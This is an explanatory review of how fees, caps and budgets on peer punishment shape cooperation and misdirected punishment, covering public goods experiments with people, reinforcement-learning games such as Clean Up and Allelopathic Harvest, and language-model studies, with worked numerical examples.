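# Punishment budgets and sanction costs as limits on punishment among learning agents

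## What does it mean to make punishment costly or scarce?

In peer punishment, one member of a group makes another worse off in response to something the other did, usually at some cost to the punisher. Economists have long studied it in laboratory games with people, and computer scientists now study it among learning agents, which are programs that share a resource and adjust their behaviour according to the rewards they collect. Punishment can deter free-riders, who benefit from a shared good without contributing to it, but it also destroys value and sometimes hits the wrong target. A designer who wants less punishment can deduct from an agent's reward each time it punishes, or set a punishment budget, which caps how much the agent may punish in a round or an episode (one complete run of a simulated game), no matter how much reward it would give up to punish more.

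### The public goods game

Much of the research starts from the public goods game. Each player receives some tokens and decides how many to keep and how many to put in a shared pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot and splits it equally among all the players, including those who put nothing in. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, a study of language models playing this game, write the payoff of player i as

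πᵢ = (e − cᵢ) + α(c₁ + c₂ + … + c_N) / N

where e is the number of tokens each player starts with, cᵢ is what player i contributes, N is the number of players and α is the multiplier, which lies between 1 and N. Because α is above 1, the group gains from every token in the pot. Because α is below N, the player who put the token there gets back less than a token.

The running example comes from an experiment with students around the world, reported in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008). Four players have 20 tokens each, and every token put in the pot returns 0.4 tokens to each of the four. Each player ends the round with 32 tokens if everyone contributes everything, and with 20 if nobody contributes. A lone free-rider among three full contributors keeps 20 tokens and gets 0.4 × 60 = 24 from the pot, for a total of 44, while the contributors get 24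 each. The free-rider thus ends with 12 more tokens than if they had contributed everything. This gain is the same whatever the others do, because a player loses a net 0.6 tokens on each of the 20 they contribute.

In the version with punishment, the players see one another's contributions and may then buy punishment points. For each point, the punisher pays a fee and the target loses a fine. Herrmann and colleagues used a fine-to-fee ratio of 3:1, so each token spent on punishment took three from the target. To make full free-riding unprofitable, the fines on the free-rider must add up to more than 12 tokens. That takes more than four points at 3:1 and more than twelve at 1:1, while a single point is far more than enough at 50:1.

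| Fine-to-fee ratio | Whole points needed | Punishers pay | Free-rider loses | Group loses in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 13 | 13 | 13 | 26 |
| 3:1 | 5 | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| 50:1 | 1 | 1 | 50 | 51 |

The last column matters because nobody receives the fine. A free-rider who reforms and contributes all 20 tokens adds 12 tokens a round to the group's total earnings, since the pot pays out 32 for the 20 that went in. If one dose of punishment reforms the free-rider for good, the group recovers its loss after two rounds at 3:1, three at 1:1 and five at 50:1. A high ratio keeps the cost low for the punisher, but not necessarily for the group.

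The fee and the fine also affect different decisions. In *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026) calculate what a learning agent gains by contributing instead of free-riding when each of the other players fines free-riders an amount δ. In the notation above, the gain is αe/N − e + (N − 1)δ. With the numbers of the running example, this is 8 − 20 + 3δ, so a player does better by contributing once each of the other three players takes more than 4 tokens from a free-rider. The fee isn't in the expression because a player spends the same amount on punishing others whether or not that player contributes. But the calculation assumes that the others do punish, and a fee can change whether they do.

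### Four ways to limit punishment

A fee per act is the limit that experimenters can vary most easily. In *Do Non-strategic Sanctions Obey the Law of Demand?*, Anderson and Putterman gave 216 people a new price in each of five rounds, drawn at random from nothing to $1.20, for taking one experimental dollar from another group member. People bought less punishment when it cost more, averaging more than three units for each other group member at a price of zero and 0.38 at the highest price. This is not evidence about machines, which may respond to a price differently or not learn to respond at all. Fees are also used in simulated games such as Clean Up, in which agents must clean a river before apples will grow. In the version that Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) used, an agent loses 1 unit of reward when it fires a "fining beam", and any agent the beam hits loses 50.

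A cap limits how much a player can punish. Herrmann and colleagues let each player assign at most ten points to each other player. At their 3:1 ratio, one punisher could take 30 tokens from a free-rider, well above the 12 needed for deterrence. At 1:1, one player could have taken only 10, so deterrence would have required at least two punishers. A cap per target still lets a player punish everyone to the maximum. Players have to choose between targets only when their total punishment is capped. A fee also caps the total when the punisher's money is limited, as in Anderson and Putterman's design, where nobody could spend more on punishment than they had earned in the first stage of the round.

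Simulated worlds can also limit punishment physically. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), a suite of games for testing how learning agents behave towards unfamiliar partners, includes Allelopathic Harvest, in which sixteen players plant and eat berries and can zap one another with a beam. The first zap freezes its target for 25 steps and leaves a visible mark. A second zap within 50 steps removes the target from the game for 25 steps and takes away 10 units of its reward. The shooter must wait 4 steps between shots, so it can fire at most a few hundred times in a 2,000-step episode. Distance also limits punishment. *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) defines a "sanctioning opportunity" as a situation in which one agent can punish another, which in its games requires the target to be within range of the beam. A free-rider who keeps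 away from the others may therefore escape punishment, however little reward punishers give up. Even when firing carries no direct penalty, it uses a step that the shooter could have spent eating.

The remaining kind of limit is a rule about who may be punished. Ertan, Page and Putterman (2005), in *Can Endogenously Chosen Institutions Mitigate the Free-Rider Problem and Reduce Perverse Punishment?*, had groups of people vote on such rules. No group voted to allow the punishment of high contributors, most eventually allowed the punishment of low contributors, and a minority never allowed any punishment. Designers can build similar rules into learning agents. Tang and colleagues train each agent to predict which of another agent's actions would hurt its own reward most. The agent may fine an action only if the predictor gives it a higher harm rating than it would get if the ratings were spread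 evenly over all actions. This rule depends on the predictor's accuracy, and the actions that harm an agent may not be the ones that count as free-riding.

Fees, caps and waiting times apply equally to punishing a free-rider and punishing a contributor, because they don't depend on what the target did. If punishment becomes better targeted under one of these limits, the improvement has to come from how the agents respond to it.

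### Why a fee and a cap are different

Suppose a player can punish both Ann, who kept all her tokens, and Bob, who contributed everything but punished the player last round. The player would give up at most half a token to take one from Ann, and at most a fifth of a token to take one from Bob. The player punishes a target only if the fee is within that limit. At 1:1, taking a token costs one token, so the player punishes nobody. At 3:1, it costs a third of a token, so the player punishes only Ann. At 50:1, it costs a fiftieth of a token, so the player punishes both.

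If the player instead pays no fee but has only five punishment points for the round, all five go to Ann, whom the player most wants to punish. They would still go to Ann if both desires were ten times weaker, too weak for the player to punish anyone at a 3:1 fee. Under a cap, the player's strongest desire determines who is punished, even if that desire is slight. If the player is very angry and willing to pay the fee, the fee prevents no punishment, but the cap still limits it to five points.

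Neither limit helps if the grudge is the stronger motive. If the two values are swapped, so that the player minds Bob's old punishment more than Ann's free-riding, then at a 3:1 fee the player fines Bob, the contributor, but not Ann, the free-rider. Given free points instead, the player spends them all on Bob.

Unspent punishment tokens count as earnings under a savable budget and are lost under an expiring one. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave their language models a savable budget. In each round, a model that had joined the group with sanctions received its ordinary 20 tokens plus 20 extra, and it could spend the extra tokens on rewarding other members (one token adds one) or punishing them (one token removes three). With full cooperation and no sanctions, each model would earn 52 tokens a round, of which 20 would be the unspent extra tokens. A savable budget therefore both caps punishment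 and makes it costly, because each token spent on punishment reduces the punisher's earnings by one.

An expiring budget has no such fee. On the last occasion to use it, an agent gives up nothing by spending a point, so even a trivial reason to punish is enough. Earlier on, if the budget has to last a whole episode, spending a point leaves one fewer for later, when there may be a worse offender. An agent whose budget renews every round faces no such trade-off between rounds. Two experiments with "a budget of 20" could therefore put quite different pressures on the punisher.

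### Wrong targets and missing punishers

Antisocial punishment, as Herrmann and colleagues define it, is punishment of someone who contributed at least as much as the punisher. The definition ignores what other group members gave, so a player who gives nothing and fines someone who gave 5 tokens punishes antisocially even if the rest of the group gave 20. Prosocial punishment is punishment of someone who contributed less than the punisher, or who broke the group's rule. In some of Herrmann and colleagues' 16 groups of participants there was hardly any antisocial punishment, while in others it was as harsh as the punishment of free-riders. Revenge for earlier punishment explained part of it. Bad information may be another source. *The cost of noise*, a 2022 experiment with people, found that average spending on antisocial punishment roughly doubled, from 0.42 to 0.93 money units, when noise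 was high.

Second-order free-riding means contributing but leaving others to pay for punishment. Suppose one contributor in the running example pays 5 tokens to take 15 from the free-rider, who then contributes all 20 tokens in the next round. Each contributor receives 8 more tokens from the pot. The punisher comes out 3 ahead, while the other two keep all 8 because they paid nothing. Each contributor therefore does best if another one punishes, and if they all wait, nobody does. It is unclear how often this happens, even among people. In *Dispositional free riders do not free ride on punishment*, Weber, Weisel and Gächter (2018) found that people disposed to contribute nothing spent about as much on punishing low contributors as people disposed to cooperate.

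### How a learning agent comes to punish, or stops

A reinforcement learner begins by trying actions more or less at random. When an action leads to more reward than the learner expected, the learning procedure makes that action more likely in similar situations, and when it leads to less, less likely. The learner has no motivation to enforce fairness unless the designer adds one, as Vinitsky and colleagues do by building in a motivation to punish what the group disapproves of. Without such an addition, the learner keeps punishing only if doing so increases its reward.

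Costly punishment is hard to learn because the punisher pays the fee at once but benefits only when the target has learned to contribute, which can take many updates. *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes this problem for rewards, and the same logic holds for fines. In the paper's Escape Room game, one agent has to pull a lever, and loses 1 by doing so, before another can walk through a door and collect 10. If the second agent gives the first a reward of 2 for pulling the lever, both can come out ahead. But ordinary reinforcement learning maximises reward within one episode, and the recipient generally changes its behaviour over several, so the giver may see no sign that its reward worked. A punisher in the same position sees the fee but little benefit, and learns to stop punishing. This fits Tang and colleagues' report that simply adding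 a punishing action to standard learners often fails to produce cooperation.

Some punishing actions benefit the punisher immediately, even when the target has not been free-riding. In Allelopathic Harvest, a zap freezes a rival that would otherwise be eating berries, which helps the zapper whether or not the rival planted any. An agent can therefore learn to zap for reasons unrelated to free-riding. The target, however, can learn to contribute only if it is fined more often after free-riding than after contributing.

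A fee for punishing can also affect choices other than whether to punish. In the model of *Emergence of cooperation under punishment* (2024), cooperators bear the cost of punishing, and a higher cost weakens the learners' preference for cooperating. The language-model agents of Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues differ in that a fee can influence them before they have ever paid it. They read the rules, including the prices, and a record of recent rounds, and then state a decision.

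Two questions remain about any limit on punishment. The first is whether it lowers the misdirected share (the fraction of all punishment that falls on agents who did not free-ride or break the rule) or only reduces the total amount of punishment. The second is which agents still punish once punishment is costly or scarce.

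## What does punishing cost in Clean Up, Melting Pot and similar environments?

Researchers mostly study punishment by reinforcement learners in sequential social dilemmas, which are games that run for many steps in a simulated world. Agents must therefore learn a whole course of behaviour to cooperate or defect. Designers of these games set the cost of punishing in several ways, and some state no cost.

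### Clean Up and Harvest

*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) introduced the versions of Clean Up and Harvest that later studies build on. Five agents move about a grid, see only the squares around them, and collect apples worth 1 unit of reward each.

In Clean Up, apples grow in a field watered by a river some distance away. They grow more slowly as waste builds up in the river. Hughes and colleagues add new waste with probability 0.5 at each step until it covers 40% of the river, at which point apples stop growing. Every episode starts with the river in that state, so nobody eats until somebody has cleaned. To clean, agents must fire a second beam near the river, away from the apples. A free-rider stays in the field and eats while others clean.

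In Harvest, agents free-ride by taking too much rather than contributing too little. An apple has a 5% chance per step of growing back if three or more apples are within two squares of it, 2% if there are two, 0.5% if there is one and zero if there are none. An agent that takes every apple in a patch gains a few apples, but no more will grow there for anyone.

In both games, a hit with the fining beam reduces the target's reward by 50 and the shooter's by 1, as in the version by Jaques and colleagues. However, Jaques and colleagues deduct 1 for every shot, while Hughes and colleagues deduct nothing for a miss. If one shot in five hits, an agent loses 5 per hit under the first rule, so the ratio of the target's loss to the shooter's falls from 50:1 to 10:1. Under the second rule, the agent still loses only 1 per hit. The difference probably matters most early in training, when agents fire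 more or less at random. An agent that loses reward for every shot may learn not to use the beam before it has hit anyone often enough to benefit.

Three later papers, *Should I tear down this wall?* (2020), *Kindness in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) and *Aligning Individual and Collective Objectives in Multi-Agent Cooperation* (2024), keep the fee of 1 and the fine of 50, and charge the fee for firing. Their agreement is weak evidence that 50:1 is a sensible ratio, because the 2023 and 2024 papers use the same open-source code as Jaques and colleagues. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) keeps both values but makes two changes to Clean Up. The penalty beam can also remove its target from the game for 25 steps, and each shot of the cleaning beam carries a fee of 1, the same as fining a free-rider.

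A fine of 50 is very large in these environments because an agent can eat at most one apple per step. A single hit cancels the reward from at least 50 steps of eating, or 5% of a 1,000-step episode. If an agent in Harvest would gain one apple by overharvesting, a chance of just over 2% of being hit makes that unprofitable. The shooter recovers its fee by eating one apple.

### Beams that take time instead of reward

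Hughes and colleagues note that their beam fines the target, whereas the beam in an earlier model by Perolat and colleagues temporarily removed the target from play. Beams that remove the target are still common. *Gossip Agents* (2026) has one in its version of Harvest, and in the Gathering game of *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, two hits remove a rival for 25 steps.

*Melting Pot 2.0* also has a time-out beam in its seven-player Clean Up, where a zap removes the target for 50 steps. The rules mention no fee for firing and no fine. The paper cites Hughes and colleagues for the beam, but their beam imposed a fine. A result reported for Clean Up may therefore come from a game where a player who is hit is fined 50 apples or from one where that player is removed for 50 steps.

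How much a target loses from a 50-step removal depends on what it would have done in that time. An agent removed during a good harvest loses the apples it would have picked. A cleaner loses little reward, since it was earning nothing at the river, but the whole group loses its cleaning. If nobody has cleaned, there are no apples to pick, so the target may lose nothing. A time-out is therefore weakest when everyone free-rides, whereas a fine of 50 takes away the same amount of reward at any time.

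Allelopathic Harvest combines time-outs with a fine: the first zap only freezes and marks the target, and the second takes 10 units. The loss from the freeze can be estimated from how fast berries ripen. In *Melting Pot 2.0* each unripe berry ripens with probability 5 × 10⁻⁶ × b per step, where b is the number of berries of the same colour. If all 348 plants have the same colour, at most 348 × 348 × 5 × 10⁻⁶ ≈ 0.6 berries ripen per step, or about one for each of the sixteen players every 26 steps. An average player therefore loses about one berry during a 25-step freeze. That berry is worth 1 or 2 units, depending on the player's tastes, which is much less than the 10 units taken by the second zap.

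In Commons Harvest, Melting Pot's version of Harvest, a zapped player can also lose its position. On one map, two players start inside an apple-growing area with two narrow entrances. A player zapped out of the game returns outside the area, and a guard at the entrance can easily zap it again. The zapped player may then lose far more than the steps it spent out of the game.

To train peaceful test partners for Commons Harvest, the designers gave some bots a negative reward for every zap, and those bots learned never to zap. This penalty is not part of the game that other researchers' agents play, where reward comes only from apples.

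### The hidden cost of time and position

Punishing takes time even when firing is free. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2021), in *Silly rules enhance learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, call this the opportunity cost of aiming and firing instead of collecting berries. If a punisher spends s steps on the chase and the shot, and would otherwise have earned w per step, its total cost is

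f + s × w

where f is the fee. Suppose an agent in Clean Up takes 20 steps to reach and fine a free-rider, and would otherwise have eaten an apple every four steps. It pays 1 + 20 × 0.25 = 6 to take 50, so the real ratio is about 8:1. If no apples are growing, the lost time costs nothing and the ratio is back at 50:1. The price of punishment therefore rises as cooperation succeeds, because there is more to eat.

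In Allelopathic Harvest, a player gives up little for each step spent punishing. At the rate worked out above, an average player loses less than a tenth of a berry by firing two shots at a target already in range, and about one berry by chasing a target for 26 steps. Vinitsky and colleagues use a version in which berries appear at half the rate for the same number of plants, so a player there loses roughly half as much per step. A designer can therefore change how much a punisher gives up without changing the beam.

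The beam's range determines how long an agent has to chase its target. In Vinitsky and colleagues' games, the beam reaches three squares ahead, in the shooter's own column and the columns on either side, and stops at the first agent it hits. An agent can't move and zap in the same step. The second zap should be much easier than the first because the target is still frozen. The 4-step wait in *Melting Pot 2.0* is so short that the target may have no chance to change its behaviour between the warning and the fine.

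The layout of Clean Up also makes punishing harder for some agents than for others. A cleaner has to leave the river and walk to the field to fine a free-rider, and waste builds up in the meantime. An agent already in the field has a shorter way to go, but it may well be free-riding itself. The target can also fire back, and Hughes and colleagues suggest that this danger gives agents that punish a reason not to fire at one another.

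### Prices that depend on the target

In all the games so far, the fee for punishing is the same whoever the target is. Köster and colleagues make it depend on whether the target has broken a rule. Eight agents collect berries worth 4 units each. The berries come in 24 colours, one of which is poisonous. Starting 100 steps after eating a poisonous berry, an agent gets only 1 unit from each berry, and the delay makes the cause hard to learn. In some runs the poisonous berry is also taboo, and an agent that eats one is marked with a colour that the other agents can see but it can't.

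An agent that hits an unmarked agent loses 20, the equivalent of five berries, and the target loses 35, or 1.75 times as much. If the target is marked, it still loses 35, but the punisher receives that amount and gains 15 overall. The group therefore loses 20 when the target is marked and 55 when it is unmarked. Leaving time aside, an agent that punishes without looking at the marks profits only if more than four in seven of its hits land on marked agents. Köster and colleagues regard the loss from hitting unmarked agents as a built-in check on indiscriminate punishment.

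A hit also removes the target's mark, so each mark can earn a reward only once. This limits how often agents can gain reward by punishing, though they can punish at a net loss as often as they like. The reward depends on the mark, not on whether the target did any harm. In one condition, a harmless berry was also taboo (the "silly rule" of the title), so an agent could earn a reward of 15 for punishing someone who had harmed nobody. That still counts as prosocial punishment as defined earlier, because the target broke the group's rule.

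Vinitsky and colleagues base the reward or penalty for punishing on the group's own punishment habits. They use Allelopathic Harvest and a variant of Clean Up with two kinds of pollution, in which agents do best if they all clean the same kind. The zap works the same way in both games. Each agent trains a classifier, a network that predicts from what the agent sees whether the group would punish in that situation. An agent that zaps someone receives a bonus if the predicted probability is at least one half, and a penalty otherwise. The bonus and penalty are 0.2 and 0.4 in Allelopathic Harvest, and 1 and 2 in the Clean Up variant.

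These amounts are small compared with what an agent can gain by removing a competitor. In one test, Vinitsky and colleagues set both values to 0.9 and note that this is less than the value of an apple, so an agent could profit from a disapproved zap that won it an extra apple. The same is true of the 0.4 penalty in Allelopathic Harvest, where even the least valuable berry is worth 1. And since the classifier learns from whom the agents punish, a group that starts habitually punishing contributors would reward its members for continuing.

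Vinitsky and colleagues count the target's losses in the group's reward but leave out the bonus and penalty, which are internal to each agent. The fee in Clean Up does lower the group's total, because it is part of the game's reward.

### How far these prices are from those in human experiments

The table lists the stated costs of punishing, but not the time it takes. None of these games caps how much an agent can punish in total, and a waiting time only limits how often it can do so.

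| Environment | Fee | Fine | Ratio | Other limits | Total cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Up and Harvest, Hughes and colleagues | 1 per hit | 50 | 50:1 | None stated | None |
| Clean Up and Harvest, Jaques and colleagues | 1 per shot | 50 | 50:1 if every shot hits | None stated | None |
| Clean Up, *Beyond Scalar Rewards* | 1 | 50, and up to 25 steps out | 50:1 plus lost time | None stated | None |
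| Clean Up, *Melting Pot 2.0* | None stated | 50 steps out | Not defined | None stated | None |
| Allelopathic Harvest, *Melting Pot 2.0* | None stated | First zap: 25 steps frozen. Second: 10 and 25 steps out | Not defined | 4-step wait | None |
| Berry foraging, Köster and colleagues | 20 if unmarked; gain of 15 if marked | 35 | 1.75:1 if unmarked | Target must be adjacent | None |
| Allelopathic Harvest, Vinitsky and colleagues | 0.4 if group approves of target; gain of 0.2 if not | As in *Melting Pot 2.0* | Not defined | Three-square range, waiting time | None |
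| Two-pollution Clean Up, Vinitsky and colleagues | 2 if group approves of target; gain of 1 if not | As in the row above | Not defined | As in the row above | None |

Experiments with people usually use a ratio of 3:1, as Herrmann and colleagues did, so the target loses three units for each unit the punisher spends. At least one has tried 50:1. The fining beam in Clean Up would fall close to zero in Anderson and Putterman's range of prices, and doubling its fee would raise the price per unit taken only from 0.02 to 0.04. Matching 3:1 with a fine of 50 would take a fee of nearly 17 apples. If learning agents keep punishing after a small rise in the fee, that is little evidence of what they would do at the prices people usually face, let alone of whether they respond to prices as people do.

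The smallest punishment also differs. In Herrmann and colleagues' experiment, a player could buy one punishment point against a minor offender and more against a worse one. In Clean Up, the smallest fine is 50. A mistaken hit destroys 51 units of the group's reward, but the shooter loses only 1, so the fee gives it little reason to aim carefully. Hughes and colleagues report that fines in Harvest used up huge amounts of reward even where punishment sustained cooperation.

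The only stated ratio close to 3:1 is 1.75:1, from Köster and colleagues, and it applies only when the punished agent has broken no rule. The time-out beams have no fixed ratio. To work one out, researchers would have to measure how much reward the shooter and the target each lose per hit, and in Clean Up both amounts change with the state of the river.

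## How can we tell whether scarcity curbs bad punishment or only rations it?

The example of Ann and Bob showed that the effect of a limit depends on how much the punisher wants to punish each target. An example with ten targets instead of two shows how the same limit can improve targeting in one group and worsen it in another.

### Which punishments a limit removes

Let v be the largest amount of its own reward that an agent would give up to take one unit of reward from a particular target. If an act of punishment costs a fee c and imposes a fine f, it is worth vf to the agent. The agent therefore punishes when vf > c, or

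v > c/f

At a fine-to-fee ratio of 3:1, c/f is 1/3, so the agent punishes only targets whose v is above 1/3. At 2:1, v has to be above 1/2. If punishing is free, any v above zero is enough.

The model treats the wish to punish as a taste that competes with other uses of money. Anderson and Putterman designed their experiment to test this view against the idea that angry people punish without weighing the cost. Punishment fell as the price rose, which supports the first view. Carpenter found in *The Demand for Punishment* (2003) that people also respond to changes in income, so v may depend on how much an agent has to spend. The source of v doesn't affect the calculation, so a grudge would enter the formula in the same way as the concern for equity that Fehr and Schmidt use to explain costly punishment in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999).

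Suppose that in each of two groups, one agent can punish any of ten others once. Six are free-riders, for whom the punisher's v is 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.48, 0.4 and 0.3. The other four are contributors, for whom v is 0.6, 0.45, 0.2 and 0.1 in group A. In group B, the punisher has a grudge against two of the contributors, and the values are 0.95, 0.85, 0.2 and 0.1. In the table, the extra risk from free-riding is the percentage of free-riders punished minus the percentage of contributors punished.

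| Limit | Group | Free-riders punished (of 6) | Contributors punished (of 4) | Misdirected share | Extra risk from free-riding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, punishing is free | A and B | 6 | 4 | 40% | 0 points |
| Fee, c/f = 1/3 | A and B | 5 | 2 | 29% | 33 points |
| Fee, c/f = 1/2 | A | 3 | 1 | 25% | 25 points |
| Fee, c/f = 1/2 | B | 3 | 2 | 40% | 0 points |
| Free, cap of three acts | A | 3 | 0 | 0% | 50 points |
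| Free, cap of three acts | B | 1 | 2 | 67% | −33 points |

The cap of three gives the best targeting in group A, where it curbs bad punishment because the punisher's three preferred targets are all free-riders. It gives the worst targeting in group B, where two of the punisher's three preferred targets are contributors and contributing raises the risk of punishment.

A higher fee lowers the misdirected share of punishments only if that share is larger among the punishments it removes than among all punishments before the increase. Moving from free punishment to c/f = 1/3 spares one free-rider and two contributors. Two thirds of the punishments removed were misdirected, compared with 40% of all punishments before, so the misdirected share falls to 29%. Raising c/f to 1/2 spares two more free-riders in each group. In A it also spares one more contributor, so a third of the punishments removed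 were misdirected, slightly above 29%, and the share falls to 25%. In B it spares no more contributors, and the share returns to 40%.

A lower misdirected share doesn't guarantee a stronger incentive to contribute. In group A, raising the fee from 1/3 to 1/2 lowers the misdirected share, but it spares a third of all free-riders from punishment and only a quarter of all contributors. The extra risk of punishment from free-riding therefore falls from 33 percentage points to 25.

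### Caps when there are many punishers or many rounds

A punisher that can see all ten targets before choosing responds to a cap much as it would to a fee. The cap of three has the same effect as a c/f of 0.65 in group A and 0.82 in group B. A designer can't know in advance what fee a cap will be equivalent to, because that depends on how much the punisher wants to punish.

When there are several punishers, a cap on each agent acts like a high fee for those who want to punish many targets and has no effect on those who want to punish few. This could help if the heaviest punishers are also the least discriminating. Anderson and Putterman statistically sorted their participants into three types. The type that punished most made up 22% of participants and dealt about two fifths of all punishment. When punishing had a cost, how much they punished had little to do with how much the target had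 contributed. A cap per person would have restricted this type most, though learning agents may not fall into the same types.

The cap in the example also assumes that the punisher can compare all its targets before it acts, but in a game that runs over time, agents meet their targets one after another. In *Cooperation Emergence under Resource-Constrained Peer Punishment*, Mahmoud, Miles and Luck (2016) simulated 1,000 agents that learn from experience how often to defect and how often to punish. Each agent got a new punishment budget every round, and each punishment used 2 units, so an agent with 12 units could punish others six times, either for defecting or for failing to punish a defector. When agents had 16 neighbours each, they spent most of their budgets on the first few defections of the round, and later defectors escaped. Mahmoud and colleagues randomised the order of play each round,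 because a fixed order would have let the same agents escape every time.

If the punisher in group A or B used three free punishments on the first three targets it met in random order, an average of 40% of its punishments would be misdirected in both groups. That is the same share as with no cap, so a cap used this way only rations punishment.

Mahmoud and colleagues got better results when each agent divided its budget by its number of neighbours, then spent more on defectors with worse records than the neighbourhood average. With a budget of 12 units and 16 neighbours, defection became rare in every run. But the simulation can't show whether this method curbs misdirected punishment, because its agents can punish only defectors and agents that fail to punish defectors, so no punishment is misdirected at any budget.

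### What a study needs to report

To tell curbing from rationing, a study has to report the total volume of punishment, the share that is misdirected, and how the sanction cost changes punishment of free-riders and of contributors separately. The total alone is not enough, because the cap of three cuts it from ten acts to three in both groups. The misdirected share alone is not enough either, because in group B it is 40% both when punishing is free and when c/f is 1/2, although the punisher acts half as often in the second case. The total should measure how much reward the targets lose as well as how often agents punish, because a sanction cost may lead agents to impose smaller fines.

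Measuring the price response separately for punishment of free-riders and of contributors shows why the misdirected share changes. When c/f rises from 1/3 to 1/2, punishment of free-riders falls by 40% in both groups, while punishment of contributors falls by 50% in group A and doesn't change in group B. The misdirected share falls whenever punishment of contributors drops by a larger percentage than punishment of free-riders.

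Testing two prices may not be enough. Comparing only free punishment with a ratio of 3:1 would show the same fall in both groups, from 40% to 29%, but not that a further rise helps only in A. Testing a single price also leaves out any motives too weak to overcome it. In *Individual differences in motives for costly punishment*, Claessens, Atkinson and Raihani (2026) had 2,010 people play six games in which they could pay to reduce the earnings of someone who had or hadn't stolen. The ratio was 3:1 in five of the games and 1:1 in the other. About 43% of participants never punished, but 72% of these said they would have reduced someone's bonus if it had been free. If they were right about themselves, their v was above zero for at least one target but too low for them to pay the fee.

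Another way to measure targeting is to estimate how punishment changes with the target's contribution. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, did this for language models of six sizes that played the public goods game with punishment at 3:1. A positive slope means that higher contributors received more punishment. The slope was 0.62 for a model with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) and −0.25 for the largest, with 32 billion. The slope alone can't separate curbing from rationing, because a fee that halved every punishment would also halve the slope. A fall from 0.62 to 0.31 would then look like better targeting, even though the misdirected share of punishment hadn't changed.

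Studies of language models have another problem with totals. Teo's program recorded zero punishment whenever it could not find a number in a model's answer. If that happened at random in a quarter of answers, the total and the slope would both shrink by about a quarter, and the share would barely change. If a higher fee or a reworded prompt made unreadable answers more common, the models would appear to respond to the fee even if their punishment decisions had not changed.

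### What can distort the misdirected share

When free-riding falls, whether because of a limit on punishment or for another reason, fewer proper targets remain, so the misdirected share of punishment can rise even if agents treat each type of target as before. Suppose the members of a ten-agent group punish 60% of free-riders and 5% of contributors. About 8% of punishment is misdirected when the group has five free-riders, and 43% when it has one. A study should therefore also report how often agents punish each type of target per opportunity, using something like the "sanctioning opportunities" that Vinitsky and colleagues define.

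*Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the poisonous-berry study, counts punishment of marked and unmarked agents separately. Punishment of marked agents rose as the learners got better at punishing, then fell as they ate fewer taboo berries. Without the count of berries eaten, the later fall could look like a failure to enforce the rule.

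Some misdirected punishment comes from mistaken identity. Suppose an agent has a v of 0.6 for free-riders and zero for contributors, and believes with probability q that a target free-rode. A unit of harm to that target is then worth 0.6q to the agent. At c/f = 1/3, it punishes only if it is at least 56% sure, and at 1/2 only if it is at least 83% sure. A fee can thus lower the misdirected share by making agents punish only on stronger evidence. But this works only if the agent accounts for the chance that it is wrong. An agent that is always certain will pay to punish a contributor it mistakes for a free-rider as readily as it pays to punish an actual free-rider. Researchers can check for mistaken identity by recording what the punisher saw, or by giving agents accurate information in one condition.

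Simple slips have a different effect. In their statistical model, Claessens and colleagues assume that people do the opposite of what they intend in 5% of decisions. Someone who never means to punish would have a 46% chance of doing so at least once in the twelve decisions. Half the decisions concerned people who had not stolen, so about half of these accidental punishments would be misdirected. If slips don't depend on the price, a high enough fee removes deliberate punishment and leaves the accidents, and the misdirected share of punishment moves towards 50%.

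Retaliation makes price responses harder to measure because it depends on earlier punishment. Suppose free-riders respond to half of the punishments they receive by punishing a contributor in the next round, so that a third of all punishment is misdirected. If a fee makes contributors punish half as often, retaliation halves too. Free-riders then appear to respond to the fee, even if they would have paid any amount for revenge. Revenge can also be mistaken for prosocial punishment, because a contributor who fines a free-rider purely to get even is still punishing someone who contributed less.

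Anderson and Putterman avoided much of this problem by keeping each person's random price private and putting people in completely new groups every round. Nobody could take revenge on a particular earlier punisher, and one person's price could not affect what the others had contributed. In fixed groups, researchers can look at the first round, before there is any punishment to avenge. Teo reports that the slope for the 1.5-billion-parameter model was already 1.41 in round 1, so retaliation can't explain why it punished high contributors. Teo also found almost no correlation between the punishment a model received in one round and what it dealt in the next. This is weaker evidence because the prompt for the punishment decision lists only the current round's contributions, so the models apparently had no record of earlier punishment to act on.

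### Agents with no taste for harm

A reinforcement learner that punishes only to increase its own reward has no fixed v. Let r be what the punisher gains at once, for instance by getting a rival out of the way. Let G be what it would gain if the target contributed from then on, and d the amount by which punishment raises the probability of that. Leaving aside the time it takes to punish, punishing pays if

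r + dG > c

In the running example, a free-rider who reforms gives every other player 8 more tokens a round. If a punishment costs 5 tokens and r is zero, the punisher recovers this within one round, on average, only if the punishment raises the probability of reform by more than 62.5 percentage points. If the effect lasts ten rounds, an increase of just over 6 points is enough.

The fine now matters only through its effect on r and d, so the ratio c/f no longer determines which targets the agent punishes. Suppose a designer doubles both the fee and the fine. An agent with a fixed v still punishes the same targets. A learner may stop punishing targets that the old fine was enough to reform, because it now pays twice the fee for the same result, or start punishing targets that only the larger fine reforms.

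A fee should curb misdirected punishment more reliably among such agents if they learn well. A contributor has nothing to reform, so punishing one is worthwhile only if the immediate gain, r, exceeds the fee. A fee slightly above r would end deliberate punishment of contributors while leaving it worthwhile to punish free-riders who respond. However, a learner that misses the delayed gain from reform, dG, behaves as if it were zero, so the same fee stops all its deliberate punishment. The learner then punishes only while exploring, when it tries actions at random. If it picks targets at random from six free-riders and four contributors, 40% of its punishment is misdirected, however little it punishes.

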